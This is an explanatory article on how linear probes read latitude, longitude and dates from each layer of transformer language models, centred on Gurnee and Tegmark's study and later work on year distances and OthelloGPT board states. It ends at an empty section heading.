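# How information about places, dates and other world properties becomes linearly readable across the layers of a transformer

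## How is a place or a date read off one layer of a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It learns by predicting the next piece of text over a very large collection of documents. Its training includes no separate atlas or calendar, but those documents mention many places and dates, and researchers have looked for information about both in the numbers a model computes when making a prediction.

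Researchers usually take the numbers that one layer of the model produces for a name such as "Fenway Park", the baseball stadium in Boston, and fit a linear formula that turns them into a latitude and a longitude. If the formula also works for places not used in the fitting, the layer holds information about location in a form that is easy to extract. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this method at every layer of several models, for both places and dates, and found that accuracy rises through roughly the first half of the layers and then levels off. Many later papers try to explain that curve or dispute what it measures.

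### From a name to a stack of vectors

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually a single token, and rarer words are split into several. "Fenway Park" might become "Fen", "way" and "Park", depending on the model. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version. This lookup is called the token embedding, or layer 0. It does not depend on context, so the vector for "Park" is the same in "Fenway Park" as in "Hyde Park", and no formula applied to that vector alone could determine whether the park is in Boston or London.

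Each token's vector picks up context as it passes through the transformer's blocks, which run one after another. Each block has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. In the attention step, the vector at "Park" can take in information from the vectors at "Fen" and "way". The feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, attention lets a token's vector draw on itself and on earlier tokens, but not on later ones.

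Neither step overwrites the vector. Each one computes something and adds the result on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, put the update into one equation, which in plain notation is

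h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector for one token after block ℓ. One consequence matters for everything that follows. What an early block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel earlier contributions. After the last block the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every possible next token. The final vector at "Park" therefore feeds directly into a prediction of whatever word comes after "Fenway Park".

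The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 32 blocks, so a single pass over the name "Fenway Park" leaves 33 vectors at the token "Park", one for layer 0 and one after each block. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, in the simplest case preceded only by a start-of-text marker, and saved the vector at the name's last token for each layer. The last token is the natural choice because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the vector at "Park" can reflect the whole name. Their United States dataset, which includes Fenway Park, holds 29,997 names. Each layer thus yields a table with one row per name and, for this model, 4,096 columns. The rest of the analysis uses only these tables.

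### Fitting the probe

A linear probe is a linear regression (or, for categories, a linear classifier) that researchers fit to one of these tables. For latitude it has the form

predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + b

where the a's are the 4,096 numbers in the row for "Fenway Park" and the w's and b are constants that the fitting has to find. The target in this row is about 42.3. Longitude needs a second set of weights. A date needs only one set, since a year of death or a release date is a single number; the row for "Cleopatra" gets a target of about −30.

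Researchers use such a simple probe partly because of the transformer's architecture. Every block starts by applying a linear projection to the residual stream, so later blocks can easily use a property that a linear formula can extract. A more flexible probe also makes it less clear whether the model or the probe computed the property. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that nonlinear probes may get some of their accuracy from memorizing surface patterns in their training data.

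Even a linear probe has plenty of room to go wrong. With 4,096 weights, many of them attached to columns that rise and fall together, ordinary least squares can use accidents of the sample to fit the known names closely and then do badly on new ones. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970, adds a charge for large weights. The version that Gurnee and Tegmark use is

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

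A is the table of activations, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, W holds the weights, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second is the sum of the squared weights times λ, a number that the researcher sets. The expression on the right is the exact solution, so fitting a probe takes one matrix calculation and no gradual training. (The formula omits the constant b. Subtracting the average from every column and from the targets beforehand makes up for that.)

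With a single column, the weight is Σay / (Σa² + λ). If Σay is 20 and Σa² is 10, the weight is 2 with no penalty and 1 with λ = 10. A larger λ pulls every prediction toward the average of the targets, which loses some accuracy on the known names but makes predictions for unknown ones more stable. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they work out how well a probe fitted to all the training names but one predicts the missing name, averaged over every choice of missing name. An algebraic shortcut lets them do this without thousands of separate fits. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a later study of the same kind of probe, searches 29 values of λ between 0.01 and 100,000 for transformer activations.

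Ridge regression is the right tool for prediction. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of a model for chemical structures, treats ridge as a measure of how readable a property is. Its main analysis uses ordinary regression because the fitted weights also serve as a direction for changing the model's output. Work on layer curves is mostly about readability, so ridge suits it.

None of this prevents a probe from memorizing its examples, so researchers divide the names into a training set and a test set. They fit the weights and choose λ on the training names, and they count a property as linearly decodable at a layer if the probe predicts it on the test names. New York's dataset lists many buildings that belong to one university or one airport. If some of these were in the training set, the probe could place the rest by association. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore keep each such complex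 on one side of the split, and they do the same with songs, films and books by the same creator.

### Scoring a probe

The standard score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the mean)

Suppose a researcher fits one probe at an early layer and another at a middle layer, then tests both on four places with true latitudes of 10, 30, 50 and 70 degrees.

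| True latitude | Early-layer prediction | Squared error | Middle-layer prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 400 | 15 | 25 |
| 30 | 40 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 40 | 100 | 55 | 25 |
| 70 | 50 | 400 | 65 | 25 |
| Sum | | 1,000 | | 100 |

The mean of the true latitudes is 40. Guessing 40 every time gives squared errors of 900, 100, 100 and 900, which add up to 2,000. The early layer scores 1 − 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, and the middle layer scores 1 − 100/2,000 = 0.95. A perfect probe scores 1, one that only matches guessing the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than that on the test names scores below 0.

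Two features of the example also appear in real results. First, the early predictions are too close to 40 but in nearly the right order. A rank correlation, which compares only the order, would be about 0.95 for that layer, while R² is 0.5. Gurnee and Tegmark report both measures, and the two can differ widely. Second, R² depends on how spread out the targets are. The middle-layer probe misses every place by 5 degrees, about 550 kilometers, but its R² is still 0.95 because the places are so far apart. With the same errors, the probe would be useless within a single country.

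Probe scores were stable between laboratories in the one case where someone has published a check. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of what probe scores should be compared with, includes a re-run of Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for New York City places on the smallest Llama-2. The re-run gave a low R² of 0.218, against a published 0.219.

### From one layer to a curve

Repeating the fit at every layer gives one test R² per layer, and plotting these scores against depth gives the layer curve. The 0.5 and the 0.95 above would be two points on such a curve. Each point comes from a separate regression with its own weights, and the weights that work at layer 10 may fail at layer 20. A smooth curve therefore does not mean that one fixed direction in the residual stream carries latitude from layer to layer.

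Models have different numbers of layers, so it is easier to compare them by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of blocks. Layer 20 of the 32-block Llama-2 and layer 50 of the 80-block version are both at 0.625. However, layers at the same relative depth do not necessarily do similar things. Lombardo and colleagues tracked how information about the next token moves through eight models from two families, and divided each model's depth into three phases. The middle phase was much longer in deeper models, while the last phase took up a nearly constant number of layers. If that holds more widely, the last phase fills a larger fraction of a short model than of a long one, and a drop that begins at a relative depth of 0.8 in a short model may begin at 0.9 in a long one.

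Fitting one probe per layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the sixteenth. Belinkov traces the general idea to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector.

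### What a good score leaves open

If the probe at layer 20 places Fenway Park correctly, the vector at "Park" contains enough information to work out the location, but the model may not use that information when it writes about Boston. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a vector can hold leftover information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Such leftovers are to be expected, since blocks add to the residual stream and seldom clear it.

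*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this in two definitions, each specific to a stated model, layer, property and set of inputs. A property is linearly represented if some linear formula predicts it from the vectors with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if replacing the vector with a suitably altered one changes the output correspondingly. A probe can show only that a property is decodable, so showing that the model uses it takes a causal intervention. For example, a researcher could shift the vector at "Park" until the probe's answer changed from Boston to Miami, then let the model complete "Fenway Park is in the city of" and see whether the completion also changed to Miami.

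Experiments on grammar give mixed results on whether models use the information that probes find. Belinkov describes work in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a model's activations, which improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing a highly decodable property could do little harm to the model's predictions. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a property, and the strength of that evidence varies from case to case.

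A researcher fits the probe on thousands of true coordinates, and some of the geography in its output may come from those coordinates rather than from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark give an example. If the activations record only which country a place is in, and nothing about where the countries lie, the fitting procedure can still use the training labels to assign coordinates to each country. The finished probe then puts every place near the middle of its country. Over the whole world this would get a high R², even though the model had stored no map.

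Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argued that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation it reads, and proposed control tasks that only the probe itself could learn. A cruder check is to fit the same probe to an untrained network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) includes a ridge probe for the latitude and longitude of street intersections in Manhattan, fitted on 80% of the intersections and tested on the other 20%. At layer 6 of the trained model, the probe reached an R² of 0.988 for both coordinates. On a copy of the network with random weights, it still reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. Training cannot account for those two figures, so an R² of 0.5 in that setting would not be evidence that the model had learned anything about the streets.

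## What did Gurnee and Tegmark find at each depth?

Earlier attempts to extract geographic information from language models had found little. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard concluded in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) that the models of the time did not encode much more of it than Word2Vec, an older method for learning static word embeddings. They did find more in larger models than in smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark followed up on this difference with models about a hundred times as large and about ten times as many labeled names. They presented the study as a poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations.

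### Six lists of names

They wanted places and dates at several scales, so they put together six datasets.

| Dataset | Names | Label | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | Cities, lakes, buildings and other places with a Wikipedia article |
| United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | Cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, natural places, structures |
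| New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | Schools, churches, bridges, public housing |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | People such as Cleopatra and Carl Sagan |
| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | Songs, films and books |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | *New York Times* headlines about current events |

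Most of the lists lean toward well-known items. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any world place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, because a language model might have no information about it, and they did the same for songs, films and books. For historical figures, they took the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. Most decades, presumably the early ones, must have fewer than 350, since 300 full decades would total 105,000 names, more than the list contains. The world list also leans toward the English-speaking world because it comes from English Wikipedia. For instance, Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it has far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country, which gives a probe an unintended clue to a station's location.

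The wording of the names matters too, because the probe reads the vector at the last token. About a quarter of the world places originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe reading the vector at "Iowa" could have placed the county roughly right even at layer 0, from that word's embedding. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". The probe now reads the vector at "County", but attention can still carry information forward from "Iowa", so the probe can place an obscure county within a few hundred kilometers even if the model has stored nothing about it. Similarly, many titles in the art dataset are too generic to identify a work, so the creator's name comes first, as in "Stephen King's It", which narrows the date to the span of that person's career.

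### A rise through the first half, then a plateau

Gurnee and Tegmark ran these names through three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six models from Pythia, an older family of open models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, dataset and layer, they fitted a new ridge probe on 80% of the names and scored it on the other 20%. This required 192 regressions for the smallest Llama-2 model and 480 for the largest.

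The result was fairly consistent across the six datasets. R² on the test names rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then plateaus, and larger models score higher than smaller ones. The halfway point is around block 16 in the smallest Llama-2 and block 40 in the largest. If the plateau starts at about the same relative depth in both, the rise takes about 24 more blocks in the larger model, rather than finishing after a fixed number of blocks.

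Gurnee and Tegmark describe the second half of the layers as a plateau and mention no fall near the output. They give the layer-by-layer scores only as plotted curves, and their R² tables cover a single depth, so the plateau could include a small decline. *AdaptiveK* (2025), a study that probes models for text complexity, summarizes their curve as growth followed by saturation and reports the same trajectory in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. But the correlation there falls from 0.814 at layer 22 to 0.801 at layer 24, out of 26 layers.

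Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) provide indirect evidence on the last layers in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. They tested the same world places with the same kind of ridge probe on a wide range of models, including Llama-2 and Pythia, and found that the best layer was generally the last one. This is inconsistent with a marked fall in probe performance over the last layers. It also fits poorly with a perfectly flat plateau, because if all the layers in the second half were equally good, the last would be best only occasionally. A slow rise to the end fits better, at least in these models. Godey and colleagues put each name in the question "Where is X in the world?", whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's simplest version used the bare name. In a model that reads left to right, though, the vector at the end of the name reflects only "Where is" and the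 name itself, so the rest of the question cannot have affected it.

### The scores at 60% of depth

Gurnee and Tegmark tabulate R² only at 60% depth, a little past the point where it stops rising. For each Llama-2 model, the table below gives the linear probe's score, then the score of a more flexible nonlinear probe.

| Dataset | 7B linear | 7B nonlinear | 13B linear | 13B nonlinear | 70B linear | 70B nonlinear |
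|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

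The linear score rises with every step in model size on every dataset, but the gains are uneven. The largest model leaves 42% less of the variance unexplained than the smallest on headlines, 46% less on art and entertainment, and 23% less on historical figures. If the headlines were spread evenly over ten years, always guessing the middle would give a typical error of about 2.9 years. The smallest model's R² of 0.564 on headlines would then correspond to an error of about 1.9 years, and the largest model's 0.746 to about 1.5 years.

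Gurnee and Tegmark call the gap between the Llama-2 and Pythia models especially striking. They suspect it comes more from training data than from size, since Llama-2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Comparisons within one family avoid this difference in training data.

Even within a family, larger models may score higher partly because their vectors are longer, which gives the probe more weights to work with. The probe for the largest Llama-2 has twice as many weights as the probe for the smallest. Godey and colleagues, who also found that scores rise consistently with model size, tried to rule out this explanation by joining each vector to a copy of itself, which doubles the number of columns without adding information. The scores got slightly worse. This is a weak test because a ridge probe can split each weight evenly between a column and its copy. The predictions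 stay the same and the sum of squared weights halves, so the doubling is equivalent to halving the penalty λ, and retuning λ should cancel its effect. The test therefore cannot show how thousands of extra columns that are not copies would affect the scores, even if those columns had little to do with geography. The untrained-network check described earlier would be more informative.

### Why New York scores so low

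The probes are much less accurate for New York City than for the other datasets. An R² of 0.219 means that the probe's typical error is about 88% of what it would be if the probe put every school and bridge at their average location. With the largest model, the figure is 80%. For the world dataset, the corresponding figures are 34% and 30%.

Gurnee and Tegmark expected this and attributed it to the obscurity of the places. The New York list comes from the city government's register of points of interest. They filtered world places by popularity but describe no such filter for New York, only the removal of many entries that gave the positions of buoys. Few documents mention a place like the Borden Avenue Bridge, their example of an entry, and fewer give its location. In their discussion, they write that the datasets contain many names the model has no information about, and that these names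 contaminate the activations on which they fit the probe.

Two other features of the New York dataset also tend to lower its R². First, it covers a much smaller area, so general knowledge about a place helps less. A vector that reflects only the country locates a place in the world dataset fairly well, but a vector that reflects only "New York" gives an R² of zero in the New York dataset. Second, some names are ambiguous, such as City Hall, which many cities have. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also tried prompts that state that the place is in New York. This made little or no difference, so ambiguity is probably not the main cause of the lower R².

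The New York probes still do better than chance on proximity error, a measure that takes local density into account. For each test place, it is the share of other places whose predictions land closer to the true location than the place's own prediction. Gurnee and Tegmark introduced it because an error of 500 kilometers matters much more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. Random predictions give a proximity error of 0.5. Averaged over the boroughs, the New York probes' error is 0.331 with the smallest Llama-2 and 0.262 with the largest.

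New York has the largest relative gain in R² of the six datasets, from 0.219 in the smallest model to 0.359 in the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as a sign that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. The change in unexplained variance is less encouraging, because it falls by only 18%, the smallest reduction of the six.

### Does a nonlinear probe do better?

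A linear probe might miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 256 hidden units, to the same activations. It computes 256 weighted sums of the activations, sets the negative ones to zero, and predicts the label from a weighted sum of the results. For the smallest Llama-2 model, this probe has more than a million weights, while a linear probe for latitude and longitude has 8,192.

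The extra weights add almost nothing. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the nonlinear probe scores higher than the linear one in nine and lower in the other nine. Its largest gain is 0.020, and its largest loss is 0.097, on headlines with the smallest model. The nonlinear probe can reproduce any linear formula, so when it scores lower, it has probably overfit the training names. This weakens the check a little, because overfitting could also hide a modest real advantage. On world places, however, the nonlinear probe scores higher with all three models, by 0.015 to 0.020, and removes between 13% and 19% of the variance the linear probe leaves unexplained. Part of this gain may come from longitude, which jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific, a change that a linear formula can't follow.

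Gurnee and Tegmark take the comparison as strong evidence that the representations are linear, or at least linearly decodable. It shows that a linear probe doesn't miss most of the information at 60% of depth in the Llama-2 models. It doesn't show this for other depths, which are the ones that matter for the layer curve. If an early layer held a place's location in nonlinear form, the linear score there would be low, and the rise in the curve would partly reflect a change from nonlinear to linear form.

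Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, compared the two kinds of probe at every layer in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). The linear probes' error follows the familiar pattern, falling with depth and stabilizing around the 12th of the 24 layers probed in DeBERTa-v2. But the nonlinear probes consistently beat the linear ones, by a wider margin in GPT-Neo, with similar results at all layers.

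Several differences in method could account for the disagreement. Chen and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, while Gurnee and Tegmark read only the last token of the name. Chen and colleagues' formula for the linear probe has no ridge penalty, which puts a probe with thousands of weights at a disadvantage on new cities. They also scored the nonlinear probes by distance on a sphere, which a formula linear in degrees fits poorly. Small models may also store locations less linearly than large ones. These two studies don't show which of these explanations is right, so Gurnee and Tegmark's conclusion about linearity holds for large models in the middle layers and is less certain elsewhere.

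### What the surrounding text changes

A model that predicts text from left to right processes a name before the text that follows it. After "Fenway Park", the next words might concern its location, its age or last night's game. Training should therefore favor vectors that are useful for predicting any of these continuations, so Gurnee and Tegmark expected the vectors to contain location and date even when the model wasn't prompted for them. They tested this by repeating the fits with different text before the names.

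Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place name, or "What was the release date of" before a book title, made little or no difference to the probe's scores. The probe therefore works even when the prompt does not steer the model toward geography or dates. This also makes the layer curve easier to interpret, since the curve does not reflect how the model works out the answer to a particular question.

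Putting ten random tokens before each name lowered the scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected, even though the tokens had nothing to do with the place and the name was unchanged. So the vector at "Park" in "Fenway Park" depends on the text before the name, and a layer curve describes names in only one kind of context. Writing the names in capitals also lowered the scores, though by less. This is less surprising, because a tokenizer splits "FENWAY PARK" into different, and usually more, pieces than "Fenway Park", and the early layers have to combine those pieces into one name before the model can use anything it has stored about the place.

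The only change that notably improved the scores was for headlines, where Gurnee and Tegmark read the vector at a full stop placed after the headline instead of at its last word. In one of their examples, "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", the clue to the year is "Socially Distanced", which points to the pandemic, while the last word refers to something that happens every year. They suggest that the model uses full stops to hold summary information about the sentences they end. A low score at a name's last token therefore does not show that the information is absent from the model, because it may be more readable one token later.

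### Can a probe manage with a dozen numbers?

Gurnee and Tegmark cut down the thousands of weights in their linear probes to make the probes less able to memorize. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. They fitted probes on only the first k of these components, which required a hundred to a thousand times fewer weights.

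The rank correlation between predicted and true values climbed much faster with k than R² did. A handful of components is enough to put places roughly in order from south to north, or people from early to late, but predicting the actual degrees and years accurately takes many more. Gurnee and Tegmark infer from this that space and time account for enough of the variation in the activations to appear among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs extra weights to convert the model's own coordinates into human ones. The first several components separate types of entity, which explains why the probe needs more than a few.

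This check rules out some forms of memorization. A probe with twelve weights cannot assign each of 150 countries an arbitrary position, so if it gets the order right, much of the order must already be in the activations. The probe could still be sorting places only by broad region, since a dozen components would be enough to separate the main regions of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark tested that possibility more directly by leaving whole countries and centuries out of the training names, with mixed results for places.

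### What they claimed

Gurnee and Tegmark made their conclusion more cautious between versions of the paper. In the first, they wrote that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with that inference, arguing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". In a later version, Gurnee and Tegmark claimed only "preliminary evidence" for a world model. In the abstract of the conference version, they claim that modern language models learn rich representations of space and time and "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They state separately that such representations are not a dynamic causal world model, which would have to capture how one state of the world leads to the next.

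Gurnee and Tegmark also say that a good probe score does not show that the model uses the information. They offer individual neurons that track location or date as evidence that it does, but Chen and colleagues objected that the study had established no causal link between the representations and the model's behavior. The natural test would have been to change activations and measure the effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and Tegmark explain that they did not get far with this because, in preliminary experiments, the models had trouble with basic questions about relations in space and time unless they could reason in several steps. It is hard to measure how an intervention changes answers that are already unreliable.

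Gurnee and Tegmark also left open the form of the representation. They conjectured that it is a mesh with several levels of detail, in which the model describes each place as a mixture of the nearest reference points. They did not study when in training such a structure forms, but suggested that saved copies of a model from different stages of training could show this.

Gurnee and Tegmark also did not test what makes probe performance rise with depth. They expect the components responsible to be similar or identical to those other researchers had linked to factual recall, chiefly feed-forward layers in the early and middle parts of the model, acting on the last token of a name. That would fit a curve that stops rising around the middle layers, but the probes read only the residual stream after each block, so they cannot separate the contribution of the feed-forward layers from that of attention.

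## Does the same rise appear in other models and for other properties?

Gurnee and Tegmark studied two families of models from 2023, using facts that a model has to recall, such as the latitude of Fenway Park. Researchers have since fitted linear probes at many layers for other labels, including distances between years, positions in a board game and the truthfulness of a text. Probe accuracy nearly always rises through the early layers, but it stops rising anywhere from about a tenth of the way through the model to almost the end. For some properties, it then declines instead of leveling off.

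### Places in a wider range of models

Godey and colleagues ran the broadest check on geography, reusing the list of world places. They tested Llama-2, Pythia and four other families that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and OPT, as well as several families of encoders, such as BERT, which read a whole text in both directions at once. Even the smallest models gave a rough map, and size was not the only factor in the scores. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times as large, while the multilingual models XLM-R and mGPT did somewhat worse than others of their size. Each name appeared inside a question, which may explain part of BERT's advantage, because an encoder's vector at the end of the name can also draw on the words after it.

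Godey and colleagues found that probe errors shrank on every continent as models grew, but the gaps between continents did not close. The Gini coefficient of errors across countries, a measure of inequality, rose with model size, so the remaining errors became more unequal. Errors tended to be smaller for countries named often in the training text, though this correlation was mild, and a place's population made no difference. A layer's R² therefore averages over well-documented and poorly documented places, whose curves may level off at different depths.

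Godey and colleagues score only the best layer of each model, so their results cannot show where performance plateaus, and the newest family they tested was Llama-2. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested more recent Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts named two wards (small electoral districts) in the United Kingdom, and they used linear classifiers to predict, for example, whether one lay west of the other or close to it. They counted a pair as close if the wards were at most 47.76 kilometers apart, the average distance over all pairs. Most models represented these relations in a way that carried over to a held-out region. The Mistral models consistently did worse across layers and test splits, even though they were about as large as some of the others, so models of similar size can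 differ across layers and not just at their best layer.

### Years that appear in the prompt

A model has nothing to recall when the prompt already contains the year, but its layers still change how it represents that year. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, studied this in ten open models, six from the Qwen2.5 family and four from Llama 3, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model to rate how similar two years between 1525 and 2524 were. They then took the vector at the last token of the prompt and fitted linear probes for three measures of the distance between the years. For 1925 and 2015, the measures work as follows:

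- Log distance is the difference between the logarithms of the two years, here about 0.05.
- Reference distance first replaces each year by its distance from 2025. This gives 100 and 10, whose logarithms differ by 2.3. If the years lie on opposite sides of 2025, the logarithms are added instead.
- Edit distance is the number of characters to change, insert or delete to turn one year into the other, here 3.

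Li and colleagues found that log distance became readable first in the Qwen models, in the early layers. Reference distance became readable in the middle layers and peaked in the later ones, while the R² for log distance fell sharply near the output. The two smallest Llama models mainly encoded log distance throughout their layers. In the two largest, reference distance caught up with log distance in the final layers, and both stayed readable. Edit distance also became more important in the later layers of several large models. Li and colleagues give these results as plotted curves, so the exact layers are hard to compare with those in other studies.

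They describe the sequence as a progression from a year as a plain number to a more abstract sense of time centered on the present. The similarity task suggests a simpler explanation for part of it. The probe reads the token just before the model gives its rating, and reference distance was the best predictor of those ratings in most of the models, so the late layers may contain the rating the model is about to give. The model is not about to give a rating at the end of "Fenway Park", so the late rise may not carry over to recalled facts.

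A second experiment makes it less likely that the model's answer in the rating task explains all of the late encoding. Li and colleagues entered single years in the form "Year: 1-9-2-5", with nothing to compare, and looked for feed-forward neurons that responded more strongly than when the same digits followed "Number:". Such neurons made up 0.67% to 1.71% of the total in most models and were concentrated in the middle and late layers. In the largest Qwen model, the activity of those in layer 71 of 80 tracked the logarithm of the distance from 2025, with an R² of 0.756 for past years. Layer 71 was picked afterwards as the best layer, but the result shows some late encoding of the year without a rating task.

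The language of the text can also matter. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied dates in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, each in three formats. They do not report R² by layer, but they plot the years from 1990 to 2024 along the two leading principal components of a Qwen 3 model's activations at layers 0, 7, 14, 21 and 27. At layer 0, the paths from year to year are jumbled and mostly reflect how the tokenizer splits the dates. The paths for English, German and Chinese begin to straighten at layer 14 and are nearly straight at layer 21. The path for Hausa, which has far less training text, does not become a line at any of the five layers.

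The plots cannot establish where a probe succeeds, because they show only the directions of greatest variation, and a probe might find the year in a direction with less variation at layer 7. If a straight path did mark that point, probe scores for English years would level off somewhat after the middle of this model. Bhatia and colleagues report probe scores for whole models, and these correlate with accuracy on date questions at 0.77 in English and 0.10 in Hausa. However, each language has only 35 averaged vectors, one per year, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions each. An unpenalized regression could fit almost any labels to so few examples, so these scores are not comparable with an R² from thousands of test names.

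### Board positions in Othello

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. OthelloGPT is a small transformer with eight blocks that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The lists never describe the board, so the model has to work out each position from the moves. The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), found that nonlinear probes could recover the board but linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each square belonged to the player whose turn it was, to the opponent, or to nobody, instead of whether it was black, white or empty.

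The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got right, with the positions in the model numbered as in their paper.

| Position | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
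| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The 90.9% in the last column must come from after the first block, so that column covers layers 1 to 8. It is too high to come from the token embedding, which reflects only the latest move, because always guessing the most common state of each square at that stage of the game scores 61.8%. The 62.2% and 63.4% in the other two columns barely beat that guess, so those columns probably start at the embedding, and each of their rows is one layer earlier than in the last column.

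How a probe's accuracy changes across layers depends heavily on the label it is trained to predict. A linear probe for black and white stops improving after the first block, at about 75%, because those labels don't match the way the model stores the board position. The plateau does not mean that the model has finished computing the position by then.

The error rate for mine/yours/empty falls by a similar proportion at each layer up to layer 7, although the accuracy curve appears to level off around the middle because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The error rate is 9.1% at layer 1, then 5.2%, 2.8%, 1.7%, 1.0%, 0.6% and finally 0.4% at layer 7, so each block removes between 33% and 46% of the errors that the previous one left. At the last layer it rises slightly to 0.5%. The later improvements matter for anyone who needs the whole board. If errors on different squares were independent, all 64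 squares would be right 53% of the time at layer 5 and 77% of the time at layer 7.

Parts of the same board position also become readable at different depths. A probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step, since that requires only a list of the squares already played. Which discs the latest move flipped becomes readable later. Nanda and colleagues scored a probe for flipped discs with F1, which combines the share of flipped discs that the probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. F1 rose from 74.8 at layer 1 to 97.1 at layer 6 and slipped to 96.3 at layer 8.

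### Relations between objects

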